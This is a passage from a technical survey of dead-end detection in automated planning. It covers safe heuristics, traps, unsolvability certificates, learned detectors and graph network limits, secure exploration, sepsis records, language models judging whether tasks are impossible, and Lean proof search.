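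Using pairs of facts can be worth the extra computation time. Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2017), in *Critical-Path Dead-End Detection versus NoGoods*, ran a breadth-first search on 695 unsolvable tasks with a 30-minute limit per task. Computing the heuristic with pairs took about 1,000 times as long on average as with single facts, but the search proved 285 tasks unsolvable with pairs and only 203 with single facts.

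### A truck without enough fuel

Steinmetz and Hoffmann's 2016 paper has a small example in which single facts are not enough to show that a task is unsolvable. Roads connect A with B and A with C. A truck starts at A with two units of fuel, and each drive uses one. The truck has to take package 1 from B to C and package 2 from C to B. Delivering both would take five drives, so the task is unsolvable.

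Suppose the search first sends the truck to B, leaving one unit of fuel. To deliver package 1, the truck has to drive back to A and then on to C. The drive from A to C requires "truck at A" and some fuel. Judged separately, these facts look attainable, since the truck can reach A and "one unit of fuel" is already true. The single-fact detector ignores that reaching A uses up that unit, so it outputs "don't know".

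The search therefore continues. At B the truck can load package 1, unload it again, or drive to A, which uses the last of its fuel. Once the tank is empty, nothing can move and even the single-fact detector recognises the dead end. The search has shown that both states at B, with and without the package on board, are dead ends that the detector missed.

The program responds by adding one conjunction to C: "truck at A with one unit of fuel". With package 1 on board at B, the calculation now runs as follows:

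1. Package 1 can be at C only if the truck gets to C.
2. The truck can get to C only from A, with one or two units of fuel.
3. Two units are out of reach, because no action adds fuel.
4. "Truck at A with one unit" is out of reach as well. Driving from B to A on the last unit adds "truck at A" but deletes "one unit", so it can't be the last step. Arriving at A with one unit left would require setting out with two.

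The estimate is infinite, so the detector outputs "dead end". It also outputs "dead end" for the other branch, in which the truck drives to C first. Package 2 can reach B only if the truck drives there from A, which again requires the truck to be at A with fuel. The search can discard this branch without exploring it.

| State | Single facts | With the added conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at A, two units (start) | don't know | don't know |
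| Truck at B, one unit | don't know | dead end |
| Truck at B, one unit, package 1 on board | don't know | dead end |
| Truck at C, one unit | don't know | dead end |
| Truck at A, no fuel | dead end | dead end |

The detector still doesn't recognise the starting state as a dead end. But both moves from there lead to dead ends, so the search has proved the task unsolvable.

### Learning during the search

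The program learns from a dead end only after confirming that the state is one. To confirm this, the search must expand every state reachable from it, except those the detector already recognises as dead ends, and find no goal. The simpler rule of labelling a state dead once all its successors are labelled dead fails when moves form a loop. For example, loading and unloading package 1 lead back and forth between the two states at B, so neither state could be labelled first.

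The program then works backwards from the goal, as in the numbered steps above, and picks conjunctions that let the detector recognise all those states. Steinmetz and Hoffmann prove that this is always possible. The program tries to keep the conjunctions small, because smaller ones are more likely to help the detector recognise other dead ends.

Learning changes only the set of conjunctions C, and the heuristic is safe for every C, so a poorly chosen conjunction adds computation time but can't make the detector reject a feasible state. A detector trained on labelled states doesn't have this guarantee built in.

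Computing the heuristic for every new state is slow, so the program also learns quick tests called clauses. It starts from a recognised dead end and lists all the facts that are false there. It then removes a fact from the list whenever the state would remain a recognised dead end with that fact true. For the state with package 1 on board at B, this leaves

truck at A, or truck at C, or two units of fuel, or package 1 at C

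Any state where all four are false is a dead end, because the truck is at B with at most one unit and package 1 still has to get to C, two drives away. This clause also detects the state before loading, but only the full heuristic detects the state with the truck at C. The program therefore tests the clauses first and computes the heuristic only if none of them rules the state out.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on three domains with a limited resource, such as fuel, and set the budget to between 0.5 and 1.4 times the minimum needed. They ran the same depth-first search with and without learning. A task counts as solved if the program finds a plan or proves that there is none. The last three columns show the factor by which learning reduced the number of states visited, on tasks that both versions solved.

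| Domain | Tasks | Solved without learning | Solved with learning | Smallest reduction | Geometric mean | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMystery | 300 | 52 | 184 | 7.5 | 412 | 18,118 |
| Rovers | 300 | 12 | 208 | 58.9 | 681 | 70,402 |
| TPP | 50 | 17 | 25 | 1 | 34 | 1,584 |

The entire reduction in visited states comes from recognising dead ends that the search had not yet explored. If the new conjunctions exposed only dead ends it had already explored, both versions would visit the same states.

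Learning did not reduce the search at all on six TPP tasks with generous budgets. In most of the other domains tested, learning often let the search visit far fewer states, but took more time than it saved. Merge-and-shrink, a rival technique, groups states before the search until the task is small enough to examine completely. The better of two planners using it solved more tasks than the learning search in NoMystery (253) and TPP (31), but only 147 in Rovers.

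### Traps

Another way to prove a dead end is to find a set of states that no action leads out of. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) calls such a set a trap. If a trap contains no goal state, every state in it is a dead end.

In one of their examples, X and Y both start at 1 and the goal is for both to be 3. Each action raises one of them by 1, but raising X to 3 resets Y to 1, and raising Y to 3 resets X to 1. Reasoning about single facts doesn't reveal that the goal is unreachable, because X = 3 and Y = 3 can each be reached separately. The states in which at least one variable is below 3 form a trap, since every action that raises one variable to 3 resets the other to 1.

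Their program computes traps before the search. It describes them by combinations of at most k facts and takes time exponential in k. In *Search and Learn* (2017), Steinmetz and Hoffmann instead learn traps during the search. They also allow a trap to have exits, provided each one leads to a state that another detector already recognises as a dead end.

When the search finishes exploring a group of dead ends, the program looks for short descriptions of them. For each state, it first keeps a single variable whose value differs from its goal value. It then adds variables back until no action leads out of the described set, except into recognised dead ends. A short description usually covers many states the search has never visited, but the method is still safe because the program checks this condition against the actions.

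When used as the only detector, trap learning raised the number of tasks proved unsolvable from 26 to 143 out of 150 in NoMystery, from 3 to 142 out of 150 in Rovers, and from 5 to 19 out of 25 in TPP. On 327 tasks from a 2016 competition for proving unsolvability, the total barely changed, from 131 to 129. In peg solitaire, the learned descriptions did not generalise at all, and the number of proofs fell from 24 to 18. In a bartending domain, it fell from 12 to 0 because learning often used up the available time.

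Trap learning works better alongside other detectors. Aidos, the winner of that competition, proved 558 of 691 tasks unsolvable. To make it compatible with trap learning, Steinmetz and Hoffmann had to switch off two of its techniques, which lowered the total to 544. Adding trap learning then raised it to 586.

### Why perfect detection is as hard as planning

Perfect dead-end detection and deciding whether a plan exists are equally hard. A perfect detector applied to a task's initial state would show whether the task has a solution. A program that can decide whether any task has a solution is also a perfect detector, because any state can serve as the initial state of a new task.

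Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, so perfect dead-end detection is too. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. A task with n facts can have 2ⁿ states, and even its shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs.

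Better conjunctions or clauses can't remove this difficulty in general. In their paper on nogoods, Steinmetz and Hoffmann show that a single formula, computed before the search, can replace the whole critical-path test, but the formula can be exponentially large. They could build it for 431 of the 695 tasks with single facts and for only 16 with pairs.

The PSPACE result concerns the worst case, and many tasks are much easier. *The FF Planning System* notes that in almost all the benchmark domains of its time, a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. It is also sometimes practical to build a perfect detector. One planner in the *Search and Learn* comparison used merge-and-shrink to build one before searching. It proved 295 of 325 resource-limited tasks unsolvable, but only 116 of the 327 competition tasks.

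### Certificates of unsolvability

A safe method can still give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. The 2016 competition could not check proofs of unsolvability. To discourage guessing, it disqualified a planner from a whole domain if the planner wrongly reported a task in that domain as unsolvable.

The inductive certificates of Eriksson and colleagues, introduced earlier, make such claims checkable. Each one is a trap without a goal state, and the planner can describe it with a logical formula instead of a list of states. A checker then runs three tests:

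1. The state satisfies the formula.
2. No goal state satisfies it.
3. For every action, if a state satisfies the formula and the action is possible there, the resulting state satisfies it too.

The checker tests each action by logical inference, so it doesn't have to go through the states one by one. For several kinds of formula, the test takes polynomial time in the size of the formula and the task.

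In the truck example, one such formula combines four conditions:

- There are not two units of fuel.
- The truck is not at A with one unit.
- The truck is not at B.
- Package 2 is not at B.

The state with the truck at C and one unit of fuel satisfies all four conditions, and so do the states with the truck at A and no fuel. No goal state does, because the goal requires package 2 to be at B. No action leads from a state that satisfies the conditions to one that doesn't. The truck could reach B only from A with fuel, which the first two conditions exclude. Driving from C to A uses the last unit, so the second condition stays true. Without the truck at B, no action can unload package 2 there.

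Eriksson and colleagues prove that a planner can combine such formulas with the states it has expanded. For the truck, the complete certificate consists of the formula, the starting state and the two states at B. Every move from one of these three states leads to another of them or to a state that satisfies the formula. A checker can confirm this without information about how the planner found the conjunction "truck at A with one unit of fuel".

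They tested the approach on 702 unsolvable tasks with two heuristics. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker four hours.

| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable | Proved with a certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring deletions | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Producing certificates made the planner fail on some tasks it could otherwise have solved within the limits. The checker ran out of time or memory on the unverified certificates, but found no errors in them.

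Some dead ends probably have no short certificate that a program can check quickly. If they all did, NP would equal PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, observe that certificates are exponentially long in practice unless designed with great care, though those of Eriksson and colleagues can be short for large classes of tasks.

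Recent work concentrates on making the checkers trustworthy, because a bug in a checker could let it accept a false certificate. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (2026), a master's thesis, addresses this for a later certificate system based on rules about "dead" states. The resulting checker, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, has a computer-checked proof of correctness. In this system, "dead" has a slightly wider meaning and applies to any state that no plan from the initial state passes through. This includes states that can't be reached from the initial state, even if the goal can be reached from them.

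Wang and Abdulaziz extend certification to temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. They translate the task into timed automata, a standard model of systems with clocks, and certify that the automata can't reach the goal. This proves the original task unsolvable only if the translation is correct, so they verify it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

A solver with a limited budget may need a different guarantee, that no solution is within its budget. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) defines certificates showing that every plan costs at least some amount B. Each certificate describes a property of a state together with the cost so far. It contains proofs that the property holds at the start, when the cost is 0, that every action preserves it, and that it can hold at a goal state only if the cost so far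 is at least B. If each step costs 1 and the solver has 20 steps left, a certificate for B = 21 proves that the solver can't finish in time, even if a longer plan exists. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that any valid certificate of this kind guarantees the bound.

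## Dead-end detectors learned from examples

The detectors in the previous section start from scratch on every task, so what a planner learns about one truck and road map does not carry over to the next. But tasks in the same domain often have dead ends for the same reason, so a program could learn a general rule from small tasks and apply it to large ones. Such a rule can be very quick to evaluate, but it may fail on states unlike the examples it was learned from.

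### Learning a rule from small tasks

In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way corridor to a place where several nuts need tightening. Spanners lie along the way, and each works only once. If the worker walks past too many without picking them up, the task becomes unsolvable because the worker can't go back for them.

Ståhlberg and colleagues tried to learn rules for dead ends in Spanner and five other standard domains. They generated tasks small enough for a breadth-first search to visit every reachable state within 30 minutes. A program could then label each state exactly as feasible or a dead end, whereas labels from sampled completions are noisy. The training set for each domain had at most 10,000 states. Of the dead ends, it included only those one move away from a feasible state, because a search that prunes those never reaches any dead ends beyond them.

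The rules use yes-or-no features that a program builds from the domain's vocabulary. It combines terms such as "at" and "carrying" into descriptions of sets of objects, for example the spanners at the worker's location. Each feature records whether a set is non-empty, or whether one set is larger than another or the same size. Since the features count objects without naming them, they apply to tasks of any size. The program produced between 40,000 and 83,000 features per domain.

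A rule is a list of clauses, each a combination of feature values, and it labels a state a dead end if at least one clause fits. Ståhlberg and colleagues compared three ways of finding such rules. T-PERFECT looks for the simplest set of features that distinguishes every dead end in the training data from every feasible state. In the Barman domain, that means separating about 20 million pairs of states. T-SAFE takes the dead ends one at a time and looks for the simplest clause that fits the dead end but none of the feasible training states. If it finds none, it skips that dead end. The third method grows an ordinary decision tree by repeatedly choosing the feature that best splits the remaining states. The tree isn't guaranteed to classify even the training states correctly.

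They tested the rules on up to 1,000 new states per domain. In the table, the first number in each pair is precision, the share of states labelled as dead ends that really are dead ends. The second is recall, the share of dead ends the rule finds. The last two columns give the recall of critical-path heuristics, which are safe, so their precision is always 1.

| Domain | T-PERFECT | T-SAFE | Decision tree | Single facts | Triples of facts |
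|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | no rule found | 0.97 / 0.36 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Childsnack | no rule found | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Hiking | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nomystery | no rule found | 0.87 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Spanner | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Woodworking | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

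Triples of facts find every dead end outside Spanner, but they are practical here only because the test tasks are small.

### A rule that someone can prove

All three methods found the same rule for Spanner. A state is a dead end exactly when

loose nuts + spanners left behind > spanners not yet used

With three loose nuts and five unused spanners, the worker can leave two spanners behind and still have one for each nut. Leaving a third makes the task unsolvable.

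Subtracting the spanners left behind from both sides turns the rule into "there are more loose nuts than spanners the worker can still use". When this is true, no plan exists, because each nut uses up one spanner and the corridor is one-way. Otherwise, the worker can pick up every remaining spanner on the way and tighten all the nuts. This proof doesn't depend on the length of the corridor or the number of nuts, so the rule is a perfect detector for the whole domain.

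The standard heuristics do badly here because they don't track how many spanners are left. If a planner ignores deletions, a used spanner remains usable, so one spanner is enough for all the nuts. Even the best standard heuristic in the comparison, which considers triples of facts, recognised only 31% of the dead ends.

The Hiking rule is equally readable: a state is a dead end when no available car is parked where there is a hiker. Both rules were learned from data, but the guarantee that they are correct comes from a separate argument about each domain's actions. That argument is possible because the rules are short enough to read.

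### Safe on the examples, unsafe on new states

T-SAFE never labels a feasible training state a dead end, but in Nomystery, the domain of trucks with limited fuel, this guarantee did not carry over to new states. On 500 dead ends and 500 feasible states, the rule had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.12. It therefore labelled about 69 states dead ends, of which about nine were feasible, and missed 440 dead ends.

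The method explains much of this, because each clause only has to separate one dead end from the 633 feasible states in the training set. If the features can't express why a state is dead, T-SAFE will use any accidental difference. Its Nomystery rule had 22 clauses, against one each for Spanner and Hiking. The feature generator also ignored facts that relate three things at once, which Nomystery uses, so some of the information needed for a better rule may have been missing.

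Safe detectors refined during search avoid this problem because they remain safe with every conjunction they add. A rule learned from labelled states has no such guarantee, and testing can't fully replace one. T-SAFE's Childsnack rule made no mistakes on 1,000 test states, 500 of them feasible. But a rule that wrongly rejects 0.6% of feasible states would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 500 of them. The test states also came from small tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about large tasks.

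### What a 2% false-alarm rate does to a search

The Woodworking rules have a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 1.00. For pruning, a more important measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of feasible states that the rules label dead. The rules correctly labelled all 500 dead ends, so a precision of 0.98 means that they also labelled about ten of the 500 feasible states dead (500/510 ≈ 0.98). That is a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

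Suppose that a task has a single solution path with 50 states, and that the rule makes errors on them independently. The path survives pruning only if the rule passes all 50 states, which has a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

A detector with a precision of 98% would thus make the program lose the only solution almost two times out of three. When the test set has as many dead ends as feasible states, the false-alarm rate is recall × (1/precision − 1), which gives these approximate figures for the other imperfect rules:

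| Domain and learner | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Chance that a 50-state path survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman, T-SAFE | 0.97 | 0.36 | 1.1% | 57% |
| Nomystery, T-SAFE | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.8% | 40% |
| Woodworking, all three | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 36% |
| Barman, decision tree | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3.1% | 21% |
| Childsnack, decision tree | 0.91 | 0.98 | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| Nomystery, decision tree | 0.65 | 0.92 | 50% | practically 0 |

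The Nomystery and Woodworking rules from T-SAFE are about equally likely to cut off a solution. The Nomystery rule has much lower precision mainly because it finds so few real dead ends. Precision also depends on the share of states that are dead ends. If only 1% of the states in a search were dead ends, the Woodworking rule's precision would drop from 98% to about 34%, while its false-alarm rate would stay at 2%.

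Independence is a strong assumption, and the true figure could be much better or worse. Neighbouring states share most features, so errors probably cluster. If all the false alarms fell in 2% of the tasks, the other 98% would keep all their solution paths. A task may also have many solutions. With ten separate paths and independent errors, the chance that at least one survives is about 99%. But solutions often share a bottleneck, and one false alarm there removes them all. Running the search again doesn't help, because the rule classifies each state the same way every time.

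In Woodworking the risk is unnecessary because the heuristic that uses single facts is safe and recognised every dead end in the test. In domains where the standard heuristics are weak, a program could use an unproved rule only to order states.

### Pairs of problems that a graph network cannot tell apart

The methods above can use only features that a program has listed in advance, and the list grows exponentially with the complexity of the features. A graph neural network learns its own features. It represents a task as a graph, for example with one node for each object, and gives every node a list of numbers. It updates each node's numbers over several rounds, using the numbers of neighbouring nodes. It then adds up the numbers across all the nodes and computes a score from the totals.

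Some pairs of problems get the same score however the network is trained. If two nodes start with the same numbers and always have matching neighbours, their numbers remain the same in every round. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, used this to construct a feasible problem and an infeasible one that all such networks score identically. Both are integer programs, which ask for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Each has six unknowns that can be 0 or 1, and six equations:

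| Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| x₂ + x₃ = 1 | x₂ + x₃ = 1 |
| x₃ + x₄ = 1 | x₃ + x₁ = 1 |
| x₄ + x₅ = 1 | x₄ + x₅ = 1 |
| x₅ + x₆ = 1 | x₅ + x₆ = 1 |
| x₆ + x₁ = 1 | x₆ + x₄ = 1 |

The values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 solve the problem on the left. On the right, adding the first three equations gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, which is impossible with whole numbers.

The network has one node for each unknown and one for each equation. In both problems, every unknown appears in two equations and every equation contains two unknowns. After any number of rounds, all the unknowns therefore have the same numbers, and so do all the equations. This gives the two problems equal totals and equal scores, so the program will misclassify one of them whatever threshold it uses.

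Chen and colleagues call a program "foldable" if this updating process can never tell some of its unknowns, or some of its equations, apart. They prove that for any finite collection of programs that are not foldable, some network correctly classifies every one as feasible or infeasible. In an experiment with 1,000 foldable programs, half of them feasible, networks of every size tested failed to separate the feasible programs from the infeasible ones. Foldable programs are common in practice. In about a quarter of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, the process sorts the nodes into fewer than half as many kinds as there are nodes.

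Their remedy is to give every node an extra random number, which breaks the symmetry. With this addition, a network perfectly fitted the 1,000 foldable programs, but these were the programs it was trained on. The theorem behind the remedy guarantees that for any finite collection of programs and any error probability above zero, some network has a lower probability of error on each program. It doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, and even a small chance of error makes a detector unsafe.

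The search itself can also break the symmetry. Suppose the program sets x₁ to 0 in both problems, which changes the network's input for that node. After enough rounds, the change affects all the other unknowns in the left problem but never reaches x₄, x₅ and x₆ in the right one, so the network can now tell the two problems apart. The limitation is therefore most serious at the start of a search, before the program has made any choices.

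Logic describes the same limit precisely in planning, and Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, used it to explain why networks fail in some domains. A graph network can distinguish two graphs only if some formula of two-variable counting logic is true of one and false of the other. Such a formula has only two variables, x and y, but it can reuse them and express counts, such as "x is next to at least three y". It can describe a place two steps along a corridor, but not a place an unspecified number of steps along.

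The rule for Spanner requires that last kind of relation, because a spanner left behind may be any number of steps behind the worker. Each round of updates moves information by one step, so a network with ten rounds can't connect a worker to a spanner 50 steps back. It could learn a rule that works in every short training corridor but fails in a long one. The 2022 paper solves this by computing the missing relation separately and adding it to the state as extra facts. With these facts, networks learned to solve domains they previously couldn't. Those experiments were about choosing actions, but a dead-end detector with the same kind of network has the same limit.

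### When actions have uncertain results

In the tasks described so far, every action has one known result. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, study tasks where an action may have several possible results. Their program learns rules for choosing actions, together with a description of the dead ends to avoid. The program forbids an action if any of its possible results fits the description.

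They use a stricter standard for feasibility, under which a state is a dead end if no policy is sure to reach the goal eventually, assuming that an action repeated often enough will produce each of its possible results. For example, if the only available action leads to the goal or into a pit with equal probability, the state is a dead end, even though taking that action succeeds half the time.

Missing a dead end is the dangerous mistake here, because the solver may reach it by chance. Hofmann and Geffner's correctness theorem therefore requires the description to cover every reachable dead end. It allows false alarms as long as the rules can still solve every task without the forbidden actions. Learning from small tasks doesn't guarantee either condition, but the rules are readable, and Hofmann and Geffner proved some of the learned policies correct.

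In reinforcement learning, the agent usually has no exact description of what its actions do and has to learn from experience. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) uses the ordinary definition of a dead end. An agent that enters one may still take many steps before it fails, so random exploration can waste most of its training, especially if the reward is far away.

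Their answer is a limit on how often the agent may take a risky action. Let P(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads directly to a dead end or to failure. A policy π is secure if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

P(s, a) ≥ λ implies π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a. An action with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end may be chosen at most 20% of the time. Only an action that is certain to lead there is ruled out completely.

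The agent doesn't know P, but it can learn a related quantity. It receives a reward of −1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, and future rewards are not discounted. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total reward after taking a. Then −Q(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of eventual failure. This is at least P(s, a), because failure is certain from a dead end. The policy is therefore secure if it obeys

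π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

For example, suppose an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state where even the best play fails 10% of the time. The probability of failure after this action is at least 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the policy may choose it at most 18% of the time. If all the available actions are this dangerous, the limits can add up to less than 1, and no policy can satisfy them all.

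Q describes the best possible policy, unlike the value models discussed earlier, which describe a particular solver. If actions have deterministic results, the exact Q is −1 for an action that leads to a dead end and 0 for any other, so it directly indicates whether a solution is still possible. However, Q has to be estimated from the behaviour of policies that are far from optimal, which is difficult.

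### Medical dead ends

That difficulty is clearest when the agent can't experiment at all. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. A dead end here is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and distinguished 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

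One network estimated the lowest possible probability of death after each treatment, and another estimated the highest possible probability of recovery as a cross-check. In theory, the probability of death at a dead end is exactly 1, and some threshold separates treatments that are certain to lead to one from all others. But the theorem doesn't give that threshold, and the learned estimates contain errors, so the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the fewest mistakes. They raised a red flag when the median estimate across treatments rose above 25% for death or fell below 75% for recovery. A red flag therefore indicates a high risk of death but doesn't show that death is unavoidable.

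The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Of those who died, 32.6% (about 92) had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors (about 13). Earlier, up to 48 hours before the end of the record, the method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because survivors were over nine times as common, that low rate still produced about five false alarms, compared with about eight correct identifications.

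The survivors' states can't have been dead ends, but a different treatment might have saved some of the patients who died. The records also count a patient as having died when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Deaths after treatment stops give the network little evidence about whether further treatment could have worked.

Fatemi and colleagues also found that treatments with better estimated values were available at about the time of the first flag. This is suggestive, but the records can't fully separate the effect of treatment from that of illness, because sicker patients tend to receive more aggressive treatment. The researchers had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review its recommendations. They warn that the flags are not mathematical dead ends and that nobody should use them to deny a patient care.

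### Asking a language model whether a task is impossible

A program can ask a language model to judge a state without first training it to do so. In the 2023 crossword experiment described earlier, rejecting boards that GPT-4 labeled "impossible" helped the search overall, but some of those boards were correct.

A newer test found the opposite tendency. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 planning tasks in plain English, ten of them unsolvable. For instance, one goal required a tower of blocks that formed a loop, and in another task the destination city's only truck was missing. The models could answer that a task was unsolvable, and the test checked this answer against a formal description hidden from them.

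Four models, tested with nine prompting or agent setups, recognised only 32 of 360 unsolvable cases (8.9%). More than half of the 22 cases recognised without interaction were the same task, in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models falsely claimed only once that no plan existed. A dead-end detector with that error rate at every state would get through a 50-state solution path without wrongly rejecting any of them 97% of the time.

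The study tested a version of Tree of Thoughts in which the model scored partial plans from 0 to 10 and kept the best two at each stage. It used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, recognised two of 40 unsolvable cases, and solved fewer of the solvable tasks with three of the four models.

All four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0, were old by then and had not been trained for long reasoning. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods date from that generation. Newer models are far better at finding plans, but that is a different skill from recognising that no plan exists. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234.

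Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, tested both on 899 problems, about half of them unsolvable. For the 24 game, a program tried every combination of the four numbers, so the labels are exact. The whole collection also includes mazes, other logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The table gives the share of solvable problems that each model solved and the share of unsolvable ones that it recognised:

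| Model | 24 game: solved | 24 game: recognised as unsolvable | All problems: solved | All problems: recognised as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 77.5% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.1 (low setting) | 14.0% | 50.0% | 45.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 17.0% | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 94.5% | 99.0% | 69.4% | 87.5% |

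Recognition was much worse in mathematics, where the unsolvable problems were competition questions with a hidden contradiction. Gemini-3 solved 95% of the solvable questions but recognised only 21.2% of the contradictory ones.

The figures for solvable problems put an upper limit on false alarms. Gemini-3 failed on 6% of the solvable 24 puzzles, so it called at most 6% of them unsolvable. Some of these failures may have been wrong answers, so the false-alarm rate could be much lower. Both studies tested whole problems, whereas a search mostly needs verdicts on intermediate states.

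The last row shows how much a small model improved after Peng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 637 problems, 289 of them unsolvable. The model earned 1 point for a correct solution or for correctly answering that none exists, lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable, and scored 0 for other mistakes. A separate reward applied when it answered that a problem was too hard.

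This scoring does not teach the caution that pruning requires. Suppose the model believes that a problem is unsolvable with probability q and, if it is solvable, would solve it with probability p. Claiming that it is unsolvable earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, while trying to solve it earns (1 − q)p. Leaving aside the option of admitting defeat, the claim pays better when

q > (p + 0.5) / (p + 1.5)

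This threshold is 60% for a problem that the model would certainly solve if it were solvable, but only 33% for one that it has almost no chance of solving. The reward can therefore favour claiming that a problem is impossible even when it is probably solvable. Raising the 33% threshold to 99% would require a penalty of 99 points instead of half a point. Peng and colleagues found that penalties above half a point improved solving only slightly and made the model much worse at recognising unsolvable problems.

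Examples of unsolvable problems were also essential. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on solvable problems, the share it solved rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but the share of unsolvable problems it recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. Longer training with unsolvable problems and the penalty raised these shares to 51.3% solved and 58.9% recognised.

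## Proof search, where every step is checked but the goal may be unprovable

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs step by step, so a solver that works inside one needs no learned model to judge whether its steps are correct. The solver still has to find out which unfinished proofs it can complete, because a step that the checker accepts can replace a provable claim with one that has no proof.

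### Goals and tactics

In Lean, a proof assistant, a state is a list of goals. Each goal consists of a claim to prove and the available hypotheses. The solver proposes a tactic, such as splitting the claim into cases or rewriting it with a known theorem. Lean either rejects the tactic or replaces the goal with zero or more new ones, and the proof is finished when no goals remain.

Lean accepts a tactic only if proofs of the new goals would together prove the old one. The new goals may therefore claim more than the old one did, and the stronger claim can be false. Take the statement that every natural number n leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 2, which Lean writes as n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1. Here are two ways to begin:

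| Tactic | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `left` | commits the proof to the first half of the "or" | n % 2 = 0 |
| `by_cases h : n % 2 = 0` | splits the proof into two cases | the original claim, given n % 2 = 0; the original claim, given n % 2 ≠ 0 |

Lean accepts both. But after `left`, the solver has to prove that every natural number is even, which is false for n = 1. Every step so far is correct but the state is a dead end, so C(s) = 1 and F(s) = 0 in the notation used earlier. Splitting into cases first leads to a proof, because `left` then works in the first case, where n % 2 = 0 is a hypothesis, and `right` works in the second.

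Goals can also depend on each other. To prove that some number x lies between 7 and 9, a prover can leave x unspecified and work on two goals, 7 ≤ x and x ≤ 9. Choosing x = 10 solves the first goal but makes the second one false. Provers that work on goals separately therefore keep goals that share an unknown together and split off only the independent ones.

### Estimating which goals the prover will close

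In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) point out that theorem proving is less forgiving than chess, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game. They note that provers often choose tactics that leave unprovable goals, and then waste much of their budget on them.

Their prover, developed at Meta, uses a policy that proposes tactics for a goal and a critic that estimates whether the prover will manage to prove it. The critic assigns probabilities to the labels "provable" and "unprovable". The names are misleading, because the critic is a value model that learns from what earlier searches achieved:

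- A goal that the search proved gets the target 1.
- A goal gets 0 if it failed, meaning that Lean rejected every tactic the policy proposed or that every accepted tactic left at least one failed goal.
- Any other goal that the search visited often enough gets the search's own final estimate for its most promising tactic.

A tactic's score is the product of the values of the goals it leaves, since the prover has to prove them all. Two goals with values 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4, and a single goal with value 0 brings the product down to 0. This treats the goals' chances as independent. The search averages these products over all its visits to a tactic, which gives Q, and next tries the tactic with the highest

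Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

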